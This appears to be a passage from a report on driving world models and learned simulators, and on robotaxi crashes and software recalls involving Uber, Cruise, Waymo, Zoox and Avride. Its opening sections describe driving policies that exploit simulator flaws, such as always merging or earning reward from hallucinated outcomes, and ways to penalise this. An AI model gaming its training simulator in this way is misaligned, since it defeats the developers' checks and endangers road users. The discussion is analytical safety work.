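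*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) uses real crashes instead. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison gave two existing world models, Vista and GEM, dashcam images taken between half a second and two seconds before a collision. The models often generated a future in which the collision never happened. The researchers then trained their own model on ordinary driving and 6,194 crash clips, giving extra weight to the parts of the image that contained other road users. It predicted the collisions more faithfully. A model that predicted a crash every time would also have done well on this test, so they tested theirs on 150 clips of uneventful driving and report a relatively low rate of false collisions.

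About 40% of that model's original training clips showed crashes, which are extremely rare on real roads. The model could therefore be useless for estimating how often a car will crash, even if it is good at choosing the safer of two paths. The researchers used it to choose between paths in 200 difficult scenes where two driving policies disagreed and only one succeeded, and it picked the better path more reliably than Vista did.

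A developer can also keep the policy away from places where the simulator is likely to fail. *DreamerAD* (2026) considers only paths close to those human drivers took, because its world model hallucinates on paths far from them. This makes training more reliable but gives the policy little practice at extreme manoeuvres. *HaWMPO* (2026), a method for robots in general, reduces the reward when a second network suspects a hallucination:

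adjusted reward = (1 − αH) × reward

H is the suspected level of hallucination, and α sets the size of the penalty. With α = 1, a trick that earns 1 point with H at 0.6 is worth 0.4, while a real success that earns 0.7 with H at 0.1 is worth 0.63, so training favors the real success. But this works only if the second network detects the hallucination, and it may miss a simulated driver who yields too readily, because that behavior looks normal.

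Comma.ai expects a simpler remedy to work, which is to keep the policy smaller than the simulator. It says such a policy "won't cheat", and that more data and computation will keep improving the simulator. A larger simulator should have fewer of the visual flaws that caused the company's earlier trouble. The merge example is harder to fix this way, because "always merge" is about as small as a policy can be and would exploit even an enormous simulator that had learned the wrong rate of yielding.

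### Waabi's 99.7% realism score

Engineers who test in a simulator need to know how closely its results match those on the road. Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, gives its simulator, Waabi World, a realism score of 99.7% in *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025). Raquel Urtasun, the company's founder and chief executive, argues that a simulator is realistic if the truck drives the same way in it as on the road, regardless of how its images look.

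Waabi measures this with paired tests. Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* explains that the company records a real truck's drive, copies one moment of it into the simulator, and lets the same driving software continue from there. Waabi then compares the simulated truck's path with the real one:

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Urtasun gives the example of a truck travelling at 30 metres per second. After 30 metres, the simulator can predict where everything will be to within 10 centimetres, an error of 0.33%. Waabi runs many thousands of tests, each lasting about 20 seconds because no simulator can re-create complex interactions for much longer.

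The method is good for finding faults in the sensor images, the model of the truck or the timing of its computer, since any of these can change the path. It is also more informative than comparing overall statistics. Urtasun points out that a truck might brake hard as often in the simulator as on the road, but for different reasons. In the simulator it might detect pedestrians who aren't there, while on the road it might misclassify scraps of tyre as something dangerous.

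However, the average can hide dangerous errors. If the error stayed at 0.3% of the distance travelled, it would reach 1.8 metres after 20 seconds at that speed. An error of that size would usually be harmless along the road, but sideways it would put part of the truck in the next lane. Waabi's published formula doesn't separate the two directions.

Rare events are a bigger problem. Suppose one 20-second drive in a million contains a dangerous situation, and the truck crashes in half of these situations in reality but in only 1% of them in the simulator. The table gives the results for 100 million drives.

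| | Ordinary drives | Dangerous drives | All drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 99,999,900 | 100 | 100 million |
| Realism score | 99.7% | 0% | 99.6999% |
| Crashes on the road | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Crashes in the simulator | 0 | 1 | 1 |

These drives cover about 37 million miles. On the road, the truck would crash about once every 750,000 miles, close to the American average for all vehicles. In the simulator, it would appear 50 times safer. The realism score would still round to 99.7%. A random sample of 10,000 drives would have only a 1% chance of including even one of the dangerous situations.

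Waabi can choose which situations it tests, and it says they include hard braking and oncoming traffic. But the five examples in Urtasun's article are all routine highway manoeuvres, mostly changing lanes or making room for merging vehicles, with scores from 99.0% to 99.8%. Jamie Shotton, Wayve's chief scientist, told Transport Topics that 99.7% was a strong result but that its significance was unclear without technical details.

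Paired tests are also limited to cases where the simulated truck does almost exactly what the real one did, so that the recording shows how everyone else should respond. Developers mostly want to use a simulator for new software that does something different, which leaves no real drive to compare it with. A high score on paired tests is therefore weak evidence that the simulator correctly predicts how other drivers would respond to a manoeuvre the real truck never made.

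Some physical tests can help fill this gap. Waabi's *mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of av safety* describes a real truck on a test track whose computer adds simulated road users to the sensor data as it drives. The brakes, tyres and computer delays are real, but the other road users' behaviour is still simulated. The Wisconsin researchers instead moved a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart across the path of a real van, which gave them camera recordings of a dangerous crossing without endangering anyone. A company could use such recordings for paired tests of emergencies, though a dummy can't show how a frightened person would react.

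### Checking a simulator against itself

Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman have a more basic objection to using simulated data both to build and to validate world models. Cummings told Axios that this was "the ultimate in hubris" and would lead to deaths. Koopman asked, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?"

They worry about cases like the merge example. Testing the policy in the simulator where it learned to push in would show 8 failures in 100 merges, but 40 would happen on the road. A second simulator trained on the same recordings would probably give a similar result to the first, because it would have learned from the same 50 merges.

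*NVIDIA OmniDreams* compares two simulators by running the same driving policy with generated images and then with images reconstructed from recordings. The traffic, physics and starting positions stay the same, so only the images could explain a difference in driving. This comparison can expose some errors, but not mistakes in the traffic model, which both simulators share.

Waymo answered the critics by citing its cars' safety record. The record comes from real driving, and a fleet whose training had gone badly wrong would be unlikely to have a good one. But it covers software that Waymo has already released, while developers need a simulator to help them decide whether the next version is safe enough to release. Waymo also said that its internal benchmarks showed the highest realism to date, but did not publish them. Waabi cited its 99.7% score, which compares its simulator with real driving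 and so partly answers Koopman's question, at least for situations its trucks have encountered. Urtasun agrees with the critics that developers should have to prove a simulator's realism before anyone relies on it.

Developers can also use a small number of real tests to correct a large number of simulated ones. Suppose a policy fails 1% of 100,000 simulated emergencies. Engineers then repeat 200 of them on a test track, where the policy fails six times, compared with twice in the simulator. The difference is two percentage points, so they raise their estimate of the failure rate from 1% to 3%. Because the correction comes from real driving, they don't have to assume the simulator is accurate. However, if the four extra failures are the only disagreements, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about half a percentage point to five points. Running another million simulations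 would hardly narrow that range, and measuring one-in-a-million failures would still require a great many real tests.

### What the rules require

The EU has the most explicit requirements for simulated evidence. Its regulation on approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, allows manufacturers to use virtual tests if they show that their simulation tools are credible. Manufacturers must address the tools' capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead sets a goal of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, and leaves much of the detail to later rules.

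In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The federal government doesn't generally approve vehicles before sale, so there is no such review in which an official would judge a simulator. Axios reported that regulators may eventually use simulated driving tests. UL 4600, a voluntary standard that Koopman helped write, calls for developers to justify their reliance on simulation as part of a wider safety case. Waabi told Transport Topics that it planned to show regulators its simulation results alongside other evidence before removing the humans from its trucks.

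Fitness for purpose is probably the hardest of the EU's five properties for a learned simulator to meet. Waabi's paired tests of lane changes, for example, would be good evidence for simulated lane changes, but a company that wanted credit for simulating a mattress falling off a lorry would need separate evidence that its simulator does this accurately.

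## Crashes and recalls in which the car misjudged what others would do

Official documents describe several collisions in which a self-driving car detected another road user but predicted the wrong movement. The most detailed account is of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with one Uber employee behind the wheel to supervise it.

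### Lost motion history in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates serious accidents. Its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash from the car's data.

Uber's software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previously recorded positions and the usual goal of objects with that label. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane had the goal of continuing along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions and started a new tracking history.

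| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Stationary after each switch, otherwise along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
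| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The sensors tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds as she walked towards the car's lane. A straight line through her recorded positions would probably have predicted the collision, but the software discarded those positions each time it changed her label. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the label had stayed the same long enough for the software to have a short history of her positions, but it still predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle normally would. It could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for someone it had continuously labelled a pedestrian, and it never gave her that label.

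Even 2.6 seconds before impact, a correct forecast would have let the car stop in time. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by up to 5 m/s² each second. With those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, and it was about 50 metres away. The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was only about 22 metres away.

The software then paused for one second before acting. Uber's engineers had programmed this pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and the human driver could take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the pause began. When it ended, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gentle slowdown, because it was designed to brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision. The car hit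 her at 39 mph. If it had braked as hard as the road allowed 1.2 seconds before impact, with a 0.3-second delay before the brakes took effect, it would have been traveling at about 19 mph when it reached her.

The supervisor was looking down towards her phone from six seconds until about one second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors.

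Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. With its system on, the simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency. Most of its advantage therefore came from braking at once, which gave her time to walk clear. This is good evidence for a separate emergency check, even one that sees no further ahead than the main system.

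After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when it relabels the object, and to brake hard even when braking can't prevent a collision. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available while the car drove itself. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That result is encouraging but limited, because the engineers already knew what the software had to detect.

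### A speeding Prius, a bus and a towed truck

The later cases come mostly from recall filings, in which a company reports a safety defect to NHTSA. Companies write these filings themselves, and the filings are much shorter than an NTSB report. Robotaxi companies usually own their cars and have often updated the software before they file.

In June 2022, a Cruise car stopped partway through a left turn because it wrongly expected an oncoming Prius to turn. The resulting crash, which Missy Cummings uses as an example, led to a recall. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), Cruise said the Prius was doing about 40 mph in a right-turn lane with a 25 mph limit. The Cruise car's "reflexive planner", a safety feature, braked hard to avoid a head-on collision. The Prius then left the turn lane and hit the Cruise car's rear right side.

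Police put most of the blame on the other driver, and many human drivers would have made the same prediction. The case is still a problem for anyone who relies on safety checks, because the emergency feature acted on a wrong forecast and stopped the car in a dangerous place. Volvo's braking only had to react to someone already on a collision course, which is easier.

Cruise's next case involved a two-section San Francisco city bus with a flexible joint in the middle. On 23 March 2023, the bus pulled out of a stop in front of a driverless Cruise car, which detected both sections. As the bus entered the lane, its rear section hid the front one from the car, and then the bus slowed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software predicted that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it. The car braked too late and hit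 the bus at about 10 mph (The Robot Report).

Supporters of world models want software to keep track of hidden things, such as a cyclist behind a bus. Cruise's software kept track of the hidden front section of the bus ahead, but it relied on an estimate of what that section was doing even though the car's sensors detected the rear section slowing down. A stopping-distance check such as RSS, if it used direct measurements of the rear section, would have required the car to brake as the gap closed, whatever the front section was doing.

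Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, called the crash unique, but also said that Cruise did not expect its cars to hit the back of a city bus "under any conditions" (Claims Journal, *GM Recalls 300 Self-Driving Vehicles to Update Software After Crash*, 2023). Cruise traced the fault to a software update it had released on 12 January, ten weeks before the crash.

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup's front wheels were turned to one side, so it travelled at an angle, partly in the lane to the right of the tow truck. A Waymo car hit it from behind. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car had passengers, and nobody was hurt.

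Waymo blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024). The formal filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), describes the defect as a possibility that the software "incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle". Waymo didn't explain what motion the software predicted. The software may have expected the pickup to move along its own length, as vehicles nearly always do. If the pickup was angled 15° from its direction of travel and moving at 10 metres per second, that assumption would put it more than 5 metres to one side after two seconds, clear of a lane it was still blocking.

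Waymo described such a combination of vehicles as exceptionally rare. That is surely true of how often its cars meet one, but two of them hit this one within minutes of each other. Both cars had the same software, so the first collision did not make the second less likely. A human driver following the tow truck might also have been confused at first, but could have watched the pickup travel at the same angle for a few seconds and kept clear.

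### Zoox's forecasts in both directions

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its software in May 2025 after a collision in Las Vegas on 8 April. A passenger car crept out of a driveway towards the lane of an empty Zoox robotaxi. James (2025), in *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident*, quotes the company's account of what happened next. The robotaxi slowed and steered right, presumably to pass behind the other car once it had pulled out, but the other car stopped to give way. The robotaxi braked hard but couldn't avoid it.

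Zoox told regulators in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) that above 40 mph its software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that another car would keep going, and then plan a path around that prediction. The confidence matters because it can change the plan even when the most likely outcome is the same. Suppose steering behind the other car has no penalty if that car keeps moving but causes a crash with a penalty of 100 if it stops, and braking early has a penalty of 2 in either case. If the software gives the car a 99% chance of continuing, steering has an expected penalty of 1, so the robotaxi steers and crashes if the car stops. If the software gives it a 90% chance, the expected penalty of steering is 10, so the robotaxi brakes.

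Zoox paused its driverless cars, found through simulation and analysis that the problem arose only above 40 mph, and resumed driving on slower routes two days after the crash. Simulation was useful here because it narrowed down a fault that the crash had already revealed.

An earlier Zoox fault shows that an overcautious forecast can also hurt people. When NHTSA closed an investigation into the company's cars, it cited Zoox's admission that its software "may have incorrectly anticipated a collision and braked unnecessarily hard". NHTSA counted four collisions to which the cars had contributed, all involving vulnerable road users and three causing injuries. The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025) links the recall to two crashes in which motorcyclists ran into the back of braking Zoox cars. Having a car brake whenever it predicts danger therefore isn't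 enough to make a bad forecaster safe.

Zoox issued another recall later in May 2025, for a problem closer to the one in Tempe. An e-scooter rider hit a stationary robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but didn't touch the rider. Zoox explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that a car starting from a stop might no longer detect a person lying next to it. The rider had been upright and visible moments earlier, so a system that kept a reliable record of nearby people would have had a reason to wait even if it could no longer detect the rider.

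### Avride's lane changes

Avride is the hardest case to classify. The company offers rides through Uber in Dallas with a supervisor in the driver's seat. NHTSA began investigating it in May 2026 after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) describes videos in which Avride's cars changed lanes into other vehicles. The agency wrote that the cars' driving might show "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

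*NHTSA SGO crash report* describes a crash in Austin in April 2026. A stationary work truck was blocking the right lane, so an Avride car signalled and began to move left. Its side hit a pickup that was driving straight ahead in the left lane.

Avride filed its recall in August. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), it attributed the problem to conditions in which the software "may execute inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". That wording fits several of the faults that Lou Tiancheng of Pony.ai distinguishes. The software may have failed to detect the pickup, or detected it and predicted that it would make room, as a model trained on human merges might. It may also have predicted the pickup's movement correctly and planned the maneuver anyway.

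To fix the problem, Avride limited how the car may move sideways and made the software block a lane change when it detects a potential conflict. The block helps only if the software can detect the conflict, which suggests that in at least some cases the information was available and the plan was at fault. The block resembles the independent checks that Waymo and Mobileye recommend, although Avride doesn't say whether it works separately from the rest of the software. The recall covers only sideways movements, but NHTSA's videos also show cars failing to slow for stopped vehicles and hitting stationary objects, which is hard to attribute to a wrong forecast of what others would do.

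The supervisors did not prevent these crashes. Avride said the sideways movements could come with too little warning for a person to correct them, so even an attentive supervisor may not have prevented the crashes, though one probably would have prevented the crash in Tempe.

### Unusual objects and ordinary ones

Only the towed pickup was an unusual object. Two-section buses are common in San Francisco, and cars creep out of driveways everywhere. The difficulty in the bus crash came from a particular order of events, in which the front section was visible, then hidden, and the bus then braked within a few seconds. That sequence fits Philip Koopman's broad definition of an edge case.

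The cases fit his heavy-tail argument less well, because a developer can expect to encounter a car hesitating at a driveway repeatedly. Ordinary hazards can still go unnoticed. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles, before one of its cars killed someone because of how the software handled people crossing away from a crosswalk.

In Tempe and in the bus crash, the software gave more weight to an assumption about how such objects behave than to movement its sensors could measure, and the same may be true of the towed pickup. The critics' claim that software can be confidently wrong is therefore well supported. Their claim that learning from data is to blame has much less support, because none of these documents shows whether a learned world model made the forecast. In Tempe, the rule that discarded the pedestrian's history was part of a design that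 engineers chose. Zoox's reference to confidence suggests that its software used probabilities, but hand-written software can do that too.

A learned model could make the same kinds of mistake. The network trained on Manhattan taxi routes lost track of the taxi's position even though it had a good map, much as Uber's software lost track of Herzberg's movement. A model trained on recordings with very few towed vehicles might also not learn that some of them travel at an angle. These are reasons to test learned models on such scenes, but the recalls don't show how the models would perform.

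### What a patch repairs

All the companies changed their software, most of them within weeks.

| Recall | Vehicles | From crash to completed update | The company's description of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, left turn (2022) | 80 | 33 days | Better "predictive performance", including in similar conditions |
| Cruise, bus (2023) | 300 | 2 days | New software release |
| Waymo, towed pickup (2024) | 444 | 32 days | New software release |
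| Zoox, driveway (May 2025) | 270 | 9 days | Software update |
| Zoox, fallen rider (May 2025) | 270 | 13 days | Software update |
| Avride, lane changes (2026) | 223 | Four to five months after the first reported incidents | Limits on sideways movement and blocked lane changes |

Supporters can point out that Cruise corrected all 300 of its cars two days after one of them had a minor collision with a bus. Human drivers don't learn from each other's accidents that quickly. Critics can reply that the correction came only after a collision, and that the next collision will involve something else.

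具身研习社 (2026), in *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？*, a Chinese column about robotaxi recalls, warns against treating a recall simply as a defect in a world model, since a failure may involve perception, prediction, planning or a combination of them. The column also says that training cannot cover every situation, and that the larger commercial danger is a cycle in which companies keep finding faults on the road, recalling the software and finding more. It proposes rebuilding each failure in a world model and varying the details. Cruise's engineers, for example, could have changed the bus's speed, hidden its front section for longer or replaced the bus with a lorry and trailer, then tested whether the new software coped with all of these.

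The column also describes a "seesaw effect" studied by Feng Shuo of Tsinghua University and researchers at the University of Michigan, in which training makes a driving model safer in some situations and less safe in others. Engineers therefore have to retest situations the old software handled well. Cruise's bus fault, which arrived in a software release, shows the need for this retesting, although Cruise didn't say what else that release was meant to improve.

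The heavy-tail dispute depends on how much each patch repaired, and the filings contain little information about that. "New software release" could mean a special rule for two-section buses or a better way of handling any partly hidden vehicle. Only Avride describes a mechanism, and Cruise gave no test results with its claim about similar conditions in 2022.

Waiting to see whether a crash recurs is a slow way to test a fix. Cruise reported one such collision in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic. Even if that was the old software's true rate, the company would have needed about 370,000 more turns without a repeat to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. Engineers could learn more quickly by testing the old and new software on related scenes that nobody used to develop the fix. If the new version also did better with lorries and trailers, that would be decent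 evidence that the fix worked for more than buses.

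## Robotaxi failures with floods, closed lanes, school buses and police signals

Waymo's cars drove into flood water, entered closed freeway lanes, passed stopped school buses and moved off when a police officer had told them to wait. They kept making two of these four kinds of mistake after the company changed their software, so Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026 give some evidence of how well such fixes work.

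A car can mishandle such hazards for several reasons. Its software can fail to detect the hazard (perception) or lose track of it when something blocks the view (memory). It can also wrongly predict what will happen if the car carries on (forecast), misjudge that danger against others (priority) or not know what the law or an official requires (rules). The company can also fail to keep the car away from conditions it can't handle (operating limits). Waymo left the cause field blank in its NHTSA filings on floods, school buses and the first closed-lane failures, but its descriptions of the defects and remedies give some clues.

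### Flood water in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The water swept the car into Salado Creek. Navarro and Clayton (2026) report in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* that another empty Waymo car had become stranded in a flood in the city earlier that month. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

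Perception worked at least partly, since the car detected the water and treated it as possibly impassable. Judging the depth is harder, because cameras and lidar show the surface of muddy water but not the road beneath. A 2.2-tonne car, 4.5 metres long and 1.9 metres wide underneath, would float once the water rose about 26 centimetres above its underside, if none leaked in. It would lose grip before that, because the water would take some of its weight off the tyres. Slowing down makes most collisions less severe, but it would not stop a car from floating in water that deep.

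The defect occurs only on "higher speed roadways", which suggests that priorities may also have played a part. Stopping on a fast road is dangerous because the car behind may not stop in time. Suppose the software rates the harm of stopping at 1 on a fast road and 0.1 on a slow one, and the harm of driving into impassable water at 50. If it estimates a 1% chance that the water is impassable, the expected harm of driving on is 0.5, so the car would stop on the slow road but keep going on the fast one. The mistake could be in the 1%, which is a forecast, or in the harm ratings, which set the priorities, and Waymo hasn't said which.

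When Waymo announced its learned simulator in February, two months before the accident, one of its clips showed a flooded cul-de-sac. The clip shows that the simulator can generate a flooded street, but not that Waymo trained its cars on floods. Waymo hasn't said whether it trained its driving policy on floods, how many it used, or whether the San Antonio car ran software trained that way, so the accident doesn't show that such training failed. The recall also concerns fast roads, unlike the cul-de-sac in the clip.

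Practice in simulation would teach a car to stay out of floodwater only if driving in counted against the car. A learned simulator trained mostly on cars passing safely through puddles might show the car getting through a flood unharmed, much as earlier driving world models generated safe outcomes for dangerous actions. The policy would then learn that slowing down was enough. Engineers could avoid this by penalising the car for entering deep water, whatever the simulator generated next.

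Waymo's first response, on the day of the accident, was to restrict driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads, using weather controls and map changes. These restrictions require a forecast of heavy rain near a low-lying road, which is much easier than judging the depth of a particular pool. However, they don't improve the car's behaviour at a flood they miss. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter sent on 11 May, noted that Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy and required an amended report describing it.

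### Closed freeway lanes

The first closed-lane incidents happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said its cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs" into construction zones. This was a failure of perception, but road crews had planned the closures, so better use of closure schedules might have kept the cars away even if they couldn't recognize the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, which included improving the cars' awareness of and response to closures.

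On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

Software that chooses a lane by forecasting collisions could easily choose a closed one. Suppose a lorry ahead brakes sharply, and the lane beyond the cones is empty. The car can fit between the cones, and for the next few seconds the closed lane may be where it is least likely to hit anything. The danger comes later, when the car reaches workers or parked machinery at freeway speed. To stay out of the lane, the software has to treat the cones as a warning about something it can't yet detect.

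Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June, and all of them had new software by 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones and gave these zones more weight relative to other hazards. A car now slows down when it detects that it might already be in one, and Waymo made it easier for remote staff to help in that situation.

The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, then three more on 9 November. Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three incidents so soon after the update aren't good evidence that it made matters worse, even though the earlier average was one every four or five days, because these incidents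 come in clusters, such as the seven on one day in May.

The regulator was also concerned about a Waymo car's behavior in a traffic break, in which a California Highway Patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on to hold traffic back while crews clear the road ahead. The Waymo car tried to overtake the patrol car and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused on first encountering a traffic break, but slowing down and staying behind the patrol car anyway. The Waymo car may have predicted correctly that it could get past without hitting anyone, but it apparently failed to treat the weaving police car as an instruction to stay back.

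California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways in November. It called their freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Three of the entries were near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo then took its cars off freeways nationwide, and on 19 November it filed a second closed-lane recall.

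The second recall covers 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers. The Machine Record cites a report that gives the number as 3,871, but that is the number in the June filing, so the report probably repeated it by mistake. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall. It reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn closed-lane incidents.

### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. Waymo's cars sometimes didn't wait, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation, the most detailed in any of these recalls. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. That feature caused no known trouble at school buses until Waymo changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The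 new version was in wide use by mid-September 2025.

After the change, a car that was waiting for a school bus sometimes predicted that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to get out of the way while the red lights were still flashing. The car had detected the bus and initially yielded to it, so perception and the basic stopping rule both seem to have worked. The forecast was wrong, and the software then prioritized moving over staying stopped. Waymo's validation layer, which is meant to reject illegal paths, evidently didn't prevent this.

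Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that on the same day a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a bus from a side street, failed to remain stopped, and passed in front of it. Media coverage led NHTSA to open an investigation.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while studying an increase in illegal passes. The company updated the cars between 5 and 17 November, and in December it recalled 3,067 vehicles. It linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The fix stops the software from prioritizing clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The car should then stay stopped even if the software wrongly predicts what the bus will do next.

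This fault probably doesn't explain every illegal pass. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* reports 20 incidents in Austin and at least six in Atlanta, more than twice the number of citations Waymo linked to the fault. The figures aren't directly comparable, because police don't issue a citation for every incident. But Waymo was investigating an increase, which implies that its cars had sometimes passed school buses illegally before the increase. Wrong advice from a remote assistant, as in the Texas case Philip Koopman described, is another possible cause.

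Austin's school district also doubted the fix was complete. In a letter to NHTSA reported by The Robot Report, the district listed 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo said software updates would solve the problem. In one incident, the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026 to find out whether the fix had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The fix didn't end the violations, but it may have made them less frequent, because the period after the update was much longer. For example, if schools had reported 25 violations in the 12 school weeks before the fix and 35 in the 35 after it, most would have come after the fix,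 but the weekly rate would have halved. Fleet growth and closer attention from schools could also have raised the later count.

Before deciding on the December recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That comparison is relevant to whether the cars add to the danger children already face, but Waymo gave no figures in its filing. (NHTSA and the NTSB are separately investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.)

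### A police officer hidden from view

Waymo's fourth problem was a defect that Rivers describes as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a car followed an officer's directions at a junction, briefly had its view of the officer blocked, and was then in a collision. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November.

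This looks like a failure of memory, similar to losing track of a cyclist behind a bus. The car needed to keep track of both the officer and the instruction. Software could track a hidden person perfectly but still treat a hand signal as valid only while the hand was visible. In that case, it would lack a rule for how long a signal lasts.

A reasonable rule would need only a simple forecast. If officers direct traffic at a junction for 20 minutes on average, and could leave at any moment, the chance that one has left during five seconds out of view is only about 0.4%, so the car should keep waiting. An officer who has driven away can't wave the car through, so it would eventually need other evidence that it can stop waiting, which could include traffic obeying the lights again.

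### Comparing the failures

The table separates the closed-lane incidents because their causes seem to differ.

| Failure | Link that probably failed | Other possible links | Strength of the evidence | Repeated after a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood, April 2026 | Forecast of consequences or priority among risks | Operating limits | Moderate: Waymo says the car detected the water, but gives no cause | Unclear |
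| Phoenix freeway closures, April 2026 | Perception of closure signs | Operating limits | Fairly strong: Waymo says the cars didn't recognise the signs | Yes, similar entries in the Bay Area in May |
| Bay Area coned lanes, May 2026 | Priority among risks or perception | Knowledge of rules | Moderate: Waymo names both but doesn't separate them | Yes, in October and November |
| Closed lanes, October and November 2026 | Perception | Priority among risks, operating limits | Weak: only a brief description of the defect | Yes, three days after an update |
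| Police traffic break, November 2026 | Knowledge of rules | Priority among risks | Weak: the behaviour is clear, but Waymo hasn't explained it | Too early to tell |
| School buses, from September 2025 | Forecast of others' intentions, then priority | Remote assistance | Strong for the original fault, weak for later incidents | Yes |
| Hidden police officer, 2026 | Memory of what is hidden | Knowledge of rules | Moderate: a clear but very short account | Too early to tell |

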